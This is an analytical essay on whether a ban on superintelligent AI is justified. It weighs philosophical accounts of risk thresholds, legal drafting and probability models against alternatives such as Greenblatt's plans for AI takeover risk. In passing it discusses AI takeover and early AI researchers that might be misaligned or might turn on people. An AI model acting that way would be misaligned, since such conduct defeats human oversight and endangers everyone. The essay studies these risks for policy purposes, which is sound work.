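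Advocates of a ban can't reject a safety standard merely because it would allow some risk of catastrophe, since the MIRI draft also allows some. They can still argue that no developer can show that a superintelligence would be safe, which is MIRI's main objection.

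## The reply that a ban governs conduct, not probabilities

Ban advocates could reply that the argument about risk tolerance misunderstands prohibition. A ban forbids every company and government from building superintelligence. If one of them builds it anyway, it has broken the rule, but those who obeyed never agreed to any amount of risk. Similarly, legislators who forbid murder don't set an acceptable murder rate, and an unsolved murder doesn't imply that they did.

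This version of the reply is a reconstruction, though some advocates, such as Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, come close to it. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), he recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Leading AI scientists offer no such reassurance about superintelligence, so Browne wants governments to prevent it outright instead of letting companies gamble. But his complaint is that the odds look bad and nobody can show otherwise, so he still treats the odds as relevant.

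### What makes a prohibition different

Philosophers call a rule of this kind a constraint, and moral theories that contain constraints deontological. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018), Tarsney tests for a constraint by asking whether you may do the forbidden thing once to prevent several later cases of it. A constraint against killing forbids one killing even to prevent five others, though that killing might be worth it if killing were merely very bad. An absolute constraint holds no matter how bad the consequences are.

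A constraint against building superintelligence would therefore forbid a government from building it even to stop a rival from building a more dangerous version. In the earlier example, a US president had a safety reason to leave the ban if a rival's secret project seemed likely enough to succeed. A president who treated the ban as an absolute constraint would stay in, which would make the agreement more stable. But if the rival was certain to succeed, staying in would mean accepting a 90% chance of catastrophe when leaving would reduce it to 30%.

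The comparison with murder is also imperfect because murderers usually know that they are killing someone, whereas a developer may not know whether a training run will produce a superintelligence.

### The developer who isn't sure

Suppose a company thinks there is a small chance that its next model will be superintelligent. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) examines theories that give one consideration lexical priority over another, meaning that it outweighs any amount of the other. He finds three possible answers to the question of what absolute rules require in cases like the company's.

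If the rule forbade any training run with some chance of producing a superintelligence, it would forbid training a spam filter, because almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero. Huemer points out that an absolute duty to keep promises, read in this way, would forbid every action, because anything you do might break a promise you have forgotten. A rule that applied only when the developer was certain of producing a superintelligence would never apply, since developers are never certain. The remaining option is to forbid runs above some threshold of probability, which the conduct reply was supposed to avoid. ControlAI's draft bill sets such a threshold in words, because its offence of recklessness requires a "substantial risk".

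A law could instead forbid people to *try* to build superintelligence. Developers generally know what they are trying to do, so they could obey without estimating anything. Such a law may be the best way to keep probability out of the rule, and it would catch companies that are open about their aims. In a June 2026 essay for the magazine Persuasion, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI quotes Sam Altman's description of OpenAI as "before anything else" a superintelligence research company.

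But under a ban, companies would stop saying such things. Huemer discusses a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The pilot says he never intended to kill innocent people as such, because the plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a soldier. A developer could similarly say that it wanted the most profitable model it could train and didn't care whether the model surpassed people at everything. Huemer expects defenders of the rule to reply that the pilot had good reason to believe his victims were innocent, and that this is enough to condemn him. They must then say how strong the reason has to be, so they still need the threshold.

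### Risks that add up

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argue that thresholds lead to contradictions. They imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save them only by shooting the skier. Under your moral theory, you should shoot him if he is doing it on purpose, but shooting him is absolutely forbidden if he doesn't know what he is doing. You can't be sure which is true.

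Suppose the theory lets you shoot when the chance that the skier is innocent is below 10%, and you put that chance at 8%, so you may shoot. Now add a second skier on another slope, who threatens ten other people and independently has the same 8% chance of being innocent. You may shoot that skier too. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 - 0.92^2, or about 15%, so the theory forbids shooting both, even though it permits each shot on its own.

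Making the threshold stricter for each act doesn't solve the problem if there are enough acts. Huemer considers a court system that absolutely must not take more than some fixed risk of punishing an innocent person. Suppose the limit is 1%, and the courts convict only when the chance of innocence is one in 100,000, a thousandth of the limit. If they convicted a million people on evidence that strong, the chance that at least one was innocent would be more than 99.99%.

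A ban that set a risk threshold for each training run would have the same problem. Suppose it allowed any run with less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a superintelligence, and developers planned a thousand runs that each had a 1-in-2,000 chance. Every run would be lawful, but if the chances were independent, any three runs together would exceed the threshold, and all thousand would have a 39% chance of producing at least one superintelligence.

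The chances probably wouldn't be independent, because developers use similar methods. If the only doubt was whether a shared method could work at that scale, all the runs would succeed or fail together, and the total would stay at 1 in 2,000. Developers would have to know how their risks were related to tell which total was closer to the truth.

They would also have to know whose runs to count. If everyone's runs count, the standard gets stricter with each new case, as Huemer points out for juries, and a company might have to cancel a run because a competitor carried out a risky one the day before. If only a company's own runs count, a newcomer could lawfully carry out a run that would be illegal for an experienced developer, and the experienced developer could avoid the limit by setting up a subsidiary.

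### Attempts to rescue the threshold

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) argues that a threshold can work if the constraint is based on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to the risk that you will wrongly shoot him, but not to the risk you impose on someone else. Each risk is 8%, which is below the threshold, so you may shoot both skiers.

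Huemer replies that the contradiction returns when several acts endanger the same person. He also thinks the approach has absurd results when victims are chosen at random. With a 10% threshold, it would forbid a soldier from ending a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. But it could allow the soldier to end the war by destroying one of ten cities at random, because each civilian would face only a 10% risk beforehand, even though a million of them would certainly die.

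Huemer concedes that repeated risks to the same person are less common than risks to different people, but with superintelligence they are the normal case. Every training run that could cause extinction endangers everyone alive, so each person could object to the total risk from all such runs. The reply by Aboodi, Borer and Enoch therefore gives little support to a ban.

Tarsney defends thresholds differently, by judging each choice separately. If you may shoot each skier, you may shoot both, even though the combined risk is 15%. He admits this is awkward, because if you could stop the skiers only by hitting both with one bullet, that single choice would carry the 15% risk and you would have to let twenty people die. If each training run were judged separately under a ban, the ban would have to define what counts as one run, and developers would have reason to split a large run into several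 small ones.

Tarsney also tries to show that the threshold need not be arbitrary. In the simplest cases, he argues, an absolute duty forbids an act once the chance of breaking the duty reaches 50%, because the safe choice is then at least as likely as the risky one to reach any given level of moral success. That threshold could allow a 49% chance of building a superintelligence, and supporters of a ban would find that far too permissive. Tarsney accepts that the figure looks too lax for serious wrongs and leaves room for stricter principles, but his argument doesn't supply a lower number for them.

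Other philosophers give up the threshold and weigh the forbidden act against its benefits. Lazar's *In dubious battle* rejects a threshold modelled on the criminal standard of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes one way to do the weighing. Suppose that saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 points, while killing an innocent person counts as minus 1,000. Then no number of lives justifies killing someone you know to be innocent. But enough lives could justify a risk of up to 10% that the person you kill is innocent, because 10% of 1,000 is 100. If a ban's supporters weighed superintelligence against the benefits of AI in this way, they would never allow anyone to knowingly build one, but they would accept some maximum risk of building one unknowingly.

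Treating superintelligence as infinitely bad would avoid that ceiling but would make every risk of it equally bad, however small. The philosopher Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, illustrates this with a doctor who must choose one of three drugs to save a patient. The drugs have a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. If a death is infinitely bad, all three are equally bad choices, though the doctor should obviously give the safest.

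Smith's solution is to let people ignore sufficiently remote risks, and he measures remoteness by how abnormal an outcome would be, not by its probability. A ban could use this measure to set a threshold without specifying a probability. A superintelligence would be an extremely abnormal result of training a spam filter. It is harder to say what would be abnormal for the largest training run in history, because nobody has done anything like it before.

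The debate remains open, but each of these workable repairs lets people take some risk of doing what the rule forbids. A ban can forbid all knowing attempts to build a superintelligence, but to forbid any risk of building one by accident, it would have to stop almost all AI work.

### Why drafters measure something else

Legislators could avoid thresholds by punishing anyone whose training run produced a superintelligence, whatever the developer had believed beforehand. Tarsney dismisses the moral version of this rule because nobody could use it to decide what to do. The punishment might also come too late, because the superintelligence would already exist.

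*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects to proposals that define the forbidden AI as whatever could lead to human extinction. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common target of proposed bans.) The paper argues that such a rule can't take effect until the damage is done, when nobody would be left to enforce it. That claim is too strong, because officials could act on a forecast that a system *could* cause extinction. But a forecast is a judgment of probability, and the developer would probably dispute it.

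The lawyer wants the law to set clear limits on the steps that lead to dangerous AI, with strict liability for crossing them. A company that crossed one would be liable whatever it intended and whether or not harm followed. Export controls and health and safety law already work this way. The lawyer accepts that courts can leave ordinary crimes somewhat vague, because mistakes about them don't end civilisation. That weakens the comparison between a ban and a law against murder, which can be enforced largely after the crime.

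Limits on the size of a training run are convenient because developers can calculate the size in advance, without predicting what the model will be able to do. Limits on behaviour are harder to apply. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives the example of a rule against advising on weapons of mass destruction. What counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows and intends. Scher expects inspectors to have similar difficulty telling harmless AI work from dangerous work.

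A developer can obey a measurable limit without judging probabilities, but whoever sets the limit has to judge them. Most American states forbid driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more, while Utah's limit is 0.05%. Drivers can obey either limit without estimating their chance of a crash, because legislators have already judged how much drinking is too dangerous, and those in Utah judged it differently from those in most other states.

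Whoever sets a training limit has to consider the combined risk of all the runs it allows. Suppose developers would carry out 300 runs a year just below the limit, or 9,000 over 30 years. If each run had an independent one-in-a-million chance of producing a superintelligence, the chance that at least one would do so is about 0.9%. If each had a one-in-100,000 chance, the combined risk would be 8.6%. Developers could comply without knowing which figure was right, but the difference would matter a great deal to the people choosing the limit, who would have to revisit the question as algorithms improved.

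The lawyer expects companies to look for ways to meet the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, especially if the only penalty is a fine afterward. A regulator could discourage this by keeping the limit vague and punishing anyone who came close to it. Developers would then have to guess what was lawful, which is the problem a measurable limit was meant to solve.

### The practical case for a firm rule

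There are good reasons not to leave risk estimates to developers, even if somebody has to make them. One is that an inspector can show that a company exceeded a fixed training limit, whereas a dispute over whether a training run had a 0.5% or a 2% chance of producing a superintelligence could last for years.

Under a firm rule, a company also can't make a training run legal by estimating the risk optimistically. A company that has spent billions of dollars preparing a run has a strong incentive to find that the risk is just below a legal maximum. Even if every company were honest, the chance that at least one underestimated the risk would grow with the number of companies. Suppose the law allowed a run whenever its developer put the risk below 1%, and ten companies independently assessed the same kind of run, which really had a 5% risk. If each had a 10% chance of wrongly putting the risk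 below 1%, there would be a 65% chance that at least one went ahead, whatever the others concluded. Under a flat prohibition, none of the ten could lawfully start.

The last reason is stigma. People may be more reluctant to take part in something that is illegal than in something that is allowed with a licence. Miotti mentions that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this is weak evidence that such reluctance can last, because fear of retaliation explains at least part of that restraint and the nuclear powers never accepted a ban on their own weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention didn't stop Soviet scientists from making biological weapons. Stigma might work better on AI researchers, who can often find other well-paid jobs, but nobody has tested this.

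The argument about optimistic estimates seems the best of the three, because it doesn't depend on anyone's good will. But all three support a firm rule because of its results, since it would lead to fewer superintelligences than a flexible one. If an expert licensing board turned out to prevent more of them, the same reasoning would support the board.

An advocate can accept this without giving up the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between a criterion of right, which determines what makes an action right, and a decision procedure, which people use when they act. Governments could choose a flat prohibition because they expect it to reduce the risk most, then require developers to follow it without calculating the risk of each run. This is probably the most defensible form of the conduct reply, but governments still have to consider probabilities when they choose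 the rule.

### The duty to stop others

Advocates also want governments to do more than refrain from building superintelligence. Miotti calls for a "doctrine of superintelligence prevention", under which members of an agreement could use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against any outsider who tried to build it. If Anyone Builds It describes monitoring and strict enforcement as necessary because some states might be reckless enough to proceed. Browne calls prohibition "a sure-shot way" to keep humans in control. This is a claim about results, and it is too strong because a ban could fail in many ways.

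A country with no AI industry can comply fully with a duty not to build superintelligence by doing nothing, but no country can be sure of complying with a duty to prevent anyone from building it, because success depends on what other people do. Governments can only make success more likely, and they have to decide how much money to spend, how much privacy to give up and how much risk of war to accept in doing so. The murder comparison doesn't help here, because a city that outlaws murder still has to decide how many police to hire.

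The ban on research also depends on this second duty. Someone who publishes a more efficient training method hasn't built a superintelligence and may never intend to, so a rule that only prohibited building one would not apply to them. *Why a research ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, justifies the restriction on the grounds that better methods would make it harder to prevent others from building superintelligence.

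The reply that a ban governs conduct therefore holds for people who are forbidden to build superintelligence. They can obey without choosing an acceptable probability of catastrophe, and a government that keeps its own promise doesn't approve of another's breach merely by having signed. But the reply is inadequate when governments set limits, pay for inspections or decide how to respond to a suspected project, because those decisions affect how much risk remains. Governments can't justify them just by pointing out that they have built nothing themselves.

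The ban's designers might still justify those choices without a numerical limit on risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a test from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". If a ban kept existing AI in use, a cancer patient diagnosed with the help of a lawful model would have received a benefit in return for the remaining risk. Someone with no access to AI would bear the same chance of extinction and might get nothing, so the designers would owe that person a better reason for keeping the chips switched on.

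## The reply that a ban need only be safer than the alternatives

Ban advocates can accept that officials have to judge probabilities and still deny that a ban needs a maximum acceptable risk. They can argue that the remaining risk is lower than the risk of any other course open to governments, without calling it acceptable. A patient might agree to an operation that kills one person in twenty because the disease kills half of those who refuse it. She would refuse an equally dangerous operation for a sore knee, so her agreement doesn't mean she considers a one-in-twenty risk of death acceptable.

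Unlike the claim that a ban governs conduct, this reply depends entirely on how likely catastrophe is, so anyone who uses it has to estimate that risk with a ban and without one.

### How MIRI compares the risks

MIRI already argues largely this way. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information through inspections. They still want it because "the alternative of racing towards ASI poses even greater risks". They also concede that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor training runs, but answer that the present course is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

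They quote Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% chance that AI turns out catastrophically, and Anthropic head Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of a disaster on the scale of human civilisation. They don't say how low the risk would have to be for their own agreement to count as safe enough, and a comparative argument doesn't require such a threshold.

Besides racing, Scher and colleagues mention licensing, a joint global project, and giving defenders early access to powerful AI as alternatives to a ban. They reject licensing for the same reason they reject other safety standards, and they doubt that defenders could keep up. Even where defenders would eventually win, AI might be able to attack vital computer systems before anyone had used it to secure them. These are good reasons to think the alternatives could fail. But a ban could fail too, so its advocates need to show that the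 alternatives are more likely to end in catastrophe.

### A break-even model

A simple model shows how much risk a temporary ban could carry and still be safer than going ahead. It uses three probabilities:

- **q** is the chance of catastrophe if development continues now.
- **r** is the chance of catastrophe during the ban.
- **q′** is the chance of catastrophe from developing superintelligence after the ban, if the world gets that far.

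Comparing only the next 20 years would leave out q′ and make the ban look better than it is, because the ban would only delay some of the danger until after that period.

Catastrophe strikes during the ban with probability r. Otherwise, with probability 1 - r, developers eventually go ahead and run the later risk. The ban is therefore safer when

r + (1 - r)q′ < q

and the two options are equally dangerous when

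r = (q - q′) / (1 - q′)

| Risk of developing now (q) | Risk of developing later (q′) | Break-even risk during the ban (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | about 94% |
| 25% | 10% | about 17% |
| 10% | 5% | about 5% |

Some people hold views like those in the top row. One participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion of *AI 2040* gives a 98% chance of extinction or loss of control if the major laboratories carry on as they have. Someone that pessimistic can largely ignore the evidence about smuggled chips and secret data centres, because almost any ban would be an improvement.

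The middle row uses the top of Amodei's range. At those values, a ban that left a 20% risk while it was in force would be more dangerous than going ahead. In the bottom row, a ban has to work very well to be worth having. Only the people most certain of doom can ignore the size of r, and advocates of a ban need the support of many who are less certain.

Scher and colleagues write that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate their proposed agreement. In the model, a 10% risk doesn't by itself justify a ban. If a ban carried a 6% risk and reduced the danger of later development from 10% to 5%, the total risk would be 10.7%, slightly higher than the 10% without a ban.

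The formula also shows why the time gained by a ban has to reduce the later risk. If q′ is as high as q, the break-even value of r is zero, because the ban has only postponed the danger. People would still gain some extra years of life, but would be no more likely to avoid catastrophe in the end.

### Adding the chance of collapse

So far the model assumes that a ban lasts until governments choose to end it. Let c be the probability that it collapses first, and s the risk of catastrophe in the race that follows. If r now covers only catastrophes that happen while the ban is still in force, the three outcomes don't overlap and the total risk is

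r + cs + (1 - r - c)q′

Suppose someone in the middle row, who puts the risk of developing now at 25% and the risk of developing later at 10%, gives the ban a 5% risk while it is in force and a 50% chance of collapse. *AI 2040* gives the same 50% estimate for serious trouble with its own deal within ten years. If the resumed race is as dangerous as today's, so that s is also 25%, the total risk under the ban is 22%, only three percentage points lower than the risk of developing now. Without the chance of collapse, the total would be 14.5%.

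An overhang of unused chips could make the resumed race worse than the original. If it raised s to 30%, the total would be 24.5%, and if s rose above 31%, the ban would do more harm than good. Halving the chance of collapse would reduce the total from 24.5% to 19.5%, and so would reducing s from 30% to 20%, perhaps by limiting the supply of chips.

Collapse matters much less to the pessimist in the top row. Even if the ban had a 50% chance of collapsing and the race that followed was certain to kill everyone, the total risk would be 64%, well below the 95% risk of going ahead. An optimist in the bottom row could conclude from mild assumptions that the ban is riskier than going ahead. With a 2% risk during the ban, a 50% chance of collapse and a 12% risk in the resumed race, the total risk would be 10.4%, just above the 10% risk of going ahead.

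### How long a ban should last

A permanent ban allows no later lawful development, so the q′ term disappears. If such a ban could not collapse, it would be safer whenever r was below q, and the break-even values would rise from 94%, 17% and 5% to 95%, 25% and 10%. If it could collapse, the total risk would be r + cs.

But r and c would then have to cover an unlimited future, and both grow with time. A ban with a 50% chance of failing every ten years has about a one in a thousand chance of lasting a century. The total would then be close to s, the risk of the race after the collapse. Legislators can leave out an expiry date, as ControlAI did, but they can't make later governments keep the law, so a ban meant to be permanent might still end without anyone having planned it.

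The best length for a temporary ban depends on how quickly waiting makes superintelligence safer and on how risky the ban is. Suppose building superintelligence now carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, this risk halves every ten years, and the ban carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year. A ten-year ban lowers the total risk to about 21%, which is roughly the lowest possible. A 40-year ban raises it to 34%, above the 25% risk with no ban. If the ban's annual risk is only 0.1%, the best length is about 41 years and the total risk falls to around 5%.

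Waiting also exposes people to other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent. Astral Codex Ten mentions nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and suggests that during a delay these risks rise and the risk from AI falls until the two are equal, decades rather than centuries from now. But the right time to stop waiting is when another year would add more danger than it removed, even if the two risks are not equal then. In the example with a 1% annual risk, that happens when building superintelligence still has about a 12–13% chance of ending in catastrophe.

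Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for a long halt, which leaders could shorten if they later decided that less time was enough. That flexibility is valuable because nobody knows how fast the danger would fall, but it would also let leaders end the halt too early.

### Greenblatt's five plans

Greenblatt's October 2025 essay compares five plans, A to E, each requiring less political will than the one before. An abstract of the essay gives the risk of an AI takeover as 7% under his Plan A and 75% under Plan E. His Plan A is separate from the one in *AI 2040*, although both involve international cooperation and about ten years of slower development.

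Under Greenblatt's Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for safety work. Under Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company does this work with limited computing power and little support from the company's leaders. Under Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort on safety.

None of these is a ban, so the figures apply only to the alternatives. Suppose development after a ban carried a 5% risk. A ban that did not collapse would then be safer than Greenblatt's Plan E (75%) if its own risk stayed below about 74%, but safer than his Plan A (7%) only if that risk stayed below about 2%. Advocates therefore have to say which alternative they mean. Governments that could agree on a worldwide ban could probably also agree on something like Plan A, so 7% is the fairer comparison for anyone who trusts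 Greenblatt's estimates. The 75% is for a world in which few people with power care about the problem, and a ban would hardly be possible there.

The gap between 7% and 75% also overstates the effect of the plans themselves. Governments willing to spend ten years on safety would presumably be more careful in other ways, so some of the gap comes from the conditions under which each plan would be adopted. The figures cover only takeovers by AI and exclude other risks, such as people using AI to make biological weapons.

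Plan A has the lowest risk, but Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, probably because governments may never supply the political will that Plan A needs. A ban faces the same difficulty. It could be the safest option if enacted and still be a poor use of a campaigner's time if the campaign had almost no chance of success.

### AI 2040's slowdown against a shutdown

The AI Futures Project also defends its Plan A by comparing it with the alternatives. In a July 2026 interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo likens the plan, with its 15% chance of total catastrophe, to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but thinks every alternative is worse. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers believe people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. If they are right, a permanent ban isn't an option. A long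 shutdown might be, and the team takes its own proposal for one, Plan S, seriously.

The choice depends heavily on how safe superintelligence would be after each kind of delay. Kokotajlo thinks ten years of research by people alone probably wouldn't be enough to solve alignment. He finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person. A shutdown would leave governments without those AI researchers.

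Scher and colleagues doubt that AI systems working as researchers would solve the problem. Early systems might not be capable enough to solve it quickly, and building more capable ones would increase the danger. The early systems might also be misaligned, in which case people would need a way to get honest work out of them. Scher and colleagues concede that the approach might work if companies were far more cautious than they are today, but they call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble".

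Other supporters of a shutdown expect the extra time to help for reasons unrelated to AI research. The participant who proposed dismantling the chip industry thinks the world might make as much progress towards peace and democracy in the next 100 years as Europe has made since 1926. If the United States and China were then as friendly as France and Germany are now, restarting AI development would be less dangerous. The participant admits that this is less promising if the deal breaks early or the world isn't improving. Even an agreement with a 1% chance of failing each year would have a 37% chance of lasting 100 years.

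Another participant would use a shutdown to raise human intelligence, so that more capable people could work on alignment or find ways to avoid needing superintelligence. A member of the *AI 2040* team replies that a large increase across the whole population is very unlikely even within 60 years. The member adds that many employees of AI companies are already highly intelligent, so smarter people might build superintelligence faster.

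The 15% figure for AI 2040's Plan A needs care in this comparison because it is unclear how it accounts for deals that break down. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. If half of all deals like the one in Plan A broke down, as his team's estimate suggests they might, and each breakdown led to a race with a 50% chance of catastrophe, those races alone would create a 25% chance of catastrophe. So the 15% figure must either exclude many breakdowns or be based on the assumption that most of them end less badly.

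A fair comparison has to allow for collapse under both plans. Suppose the slowdown has a 50% chance of collapse, with a 40% risk of catastrophe if it collapses and 10% if it doesn't. Its total risk is 25%. Suppose a shutdown has a 5% risk of catastrophe while it lasts and the same 50% chance of collapse. If the race after its collapse also carried a 40% risk, the shutdown's total risk would be 25% before counting any later development, so it could not be safer than the slowdown. If a smaller stock of chips reduced the risk from that race to 30%, the shutdown would be safer as long as the risk from later development was below about 11%.

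On these assumptions, choosing between the plans requires estimating how dangerous a resumed race would be and how much people could improve the safety of superintelligence without more advanced AI. Neither side has good evidence on either question.

### What if the numbers are wrong?

Critics can object that every input to these calculations is a guess. Nobody can estimate the risk of the resumed race to within two percentage points, yet in the earlier example of a ban with a 50% chance of collapse, raising that risk from 30% to 32% was enough to turn the ban's slight advantage into a slight disadvantage.

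An advocate of the ban can answer that a comparison only requires ranking the risks correctly, even if the estimates are inaccurate. The pessimist in the top row could be wrong by 20 points about several of the inputs and still be right to prefer the ban. A government that lets development continue is also relying on a guess, because it has no better measurement of q than the ban's supporters have.

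Uncertainty about how hard alignment is can even favour a ban. Suppose alignment is either hard, so that superintelligence carries a 95% risk if built now and 60% if built later, or easy, so that the risks are 5% and 2%. A ban that can't collapse and adds a 5% risk of its own would bring the total risk to 62% in the hard case, a reduction of 33 percentage points, and to about 7% in the easy case, an increase of about two points. A government should therefore prefer the ban if it gives the hard case more than about a 5% chance.

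That result holds only if the ban is fairly safe, however. If the ban's own risk were 20%, it would cut the risk by 27 percentage points in the hard case and raise it by nearly 17 in the easy one. A government would then need to give the hard case at least a 38% chance for the ban to lower the overall risk. Someone who says "we can't be sure, so we should stop" is assuming that stopping is fairly safe.

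### The ban that governments would actually get

A negotiated ban might be worse than the one in the model. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's slowdown plan, raises this kind of objection. Its author expects that attempting the plan would not achieve the team's goals and would destroy other things the author cares about.

Another critic of the slowdown gives a fictional example of how that might happen. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and academics notice that the company's AI seems cleverer than before. The American regulator has 200 staff, who also handle complaints about biased models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time the regulator makes progress with its Indian counterpart, several competitors have probably copied the method. The critic doubts that such a system could slow algorithmic progress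 by more than a factor of two, and is more confident that governments can control chips and factories. The story is about a slowdown, but officials enforcing MIRI's restrictions on research would need to make similar judgments.

An attempt at a ban should therefore be judged on all the bans it might produce. A botched ban could be worse than none if it stopped the most careful developers while others continued in secret. If the risk of catastrophe is 25% without a ban, 15% with a working ban and 30% with a botched one, the attempt reduces the risk only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of producing a working ban.

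Scher and colleagues propose to build their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Governments could test whether they can cooperate on small things before relying on each other for large ones. But Scher and colleagues also warn that AI hardware will spread in the meantime, which would make monitoring harder. So although starting slowly reduces the chance of rushing into a bad agreement, it also increases the chance that a good one comes too late.

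The blogger thezvi, who defends the slowdown in AI 2040's Plan A, agrees that going slower would be better if possible, but treats the question as one of what governments can achieve. When critics compare a ban with a perfectly run slowdown, its supporters can likewise reply that the comparison should be with a slowdown governments could achieve.

### Benefits forgone

A comparison of catastrophe risks leaves out everything else people want from AI. Under that comparison, a ban that lowered the risk by one percentage point but delayed cures for major diseases by a century would still count as better than the alternatives. Astral Codex Ten, which supports a slowdown, calls blocking technological progress one of the worst bets in history and warns that even a little of it causes preventable poverty and death.

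The model can include these losses if we give each outcome a value. Suppose a good future with superintelligence is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and a lasting world without superintelligence is worth w. Going ahead is then worth 1 - q on average, while a permanent ban that holds is worth (1 - r)w. If r, the risk under the ban, is 5%, the ban is better when w is above about 0.05 for the person who puts q at 95%, 0.79 for someone who puts it at 25%, and 0.95 for someone who puts it at 10%. The last person should support a permanent ban only if they think life without superintelligence would be nearly as good as life with a safe one.

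A temporary ban delays the benefits instead of cancelling them, so the loss depends on how much people mind waiting. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, the participant who favoured dismantling the chip industry guessed that the financial loss would be at most about twice as large as under Plan A. Another replied that a 100-year delay must be more than twice as bad as a ten-year one, because low interest rates imply that people value benefits ten years away at more than half their value today. At an interest rate of 2% after inflation, a ten-year delay reduces the present value of the benefits by 18% and a 100-year delay reduces it by 86%, nearly five times as much.

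Kokotajlo tells people who worry about lost growth that they can enjoy that growth only if they avoid the risks. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told the news site Semafor. This is a fair answer to anyone who counts the benefits of superintelligence as certain. But it supports a ban only if the ban lowers the total risk, and his own plan would give people many of the benefits much sooner.

Ban advocates can add that existing AI could still bring many more benefits. According to an estimate in the summary of the interview by Rodriguez and Cox, AI frozen at its present level would still transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did. Since the MIRI draft would let existing models keep running, society might lose fewer benefits in the first decade or two than critics expect. The loss would probably grow after that, as people used up the easy improvements.

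A ban would also harm some people more than others. A 75-year-old with a disease that superintelligence might have cured would get nothing from a cure that arrives 40 years later. A ten-year-old could still benefit from it, and would lose many more years of life in a catastrophe.
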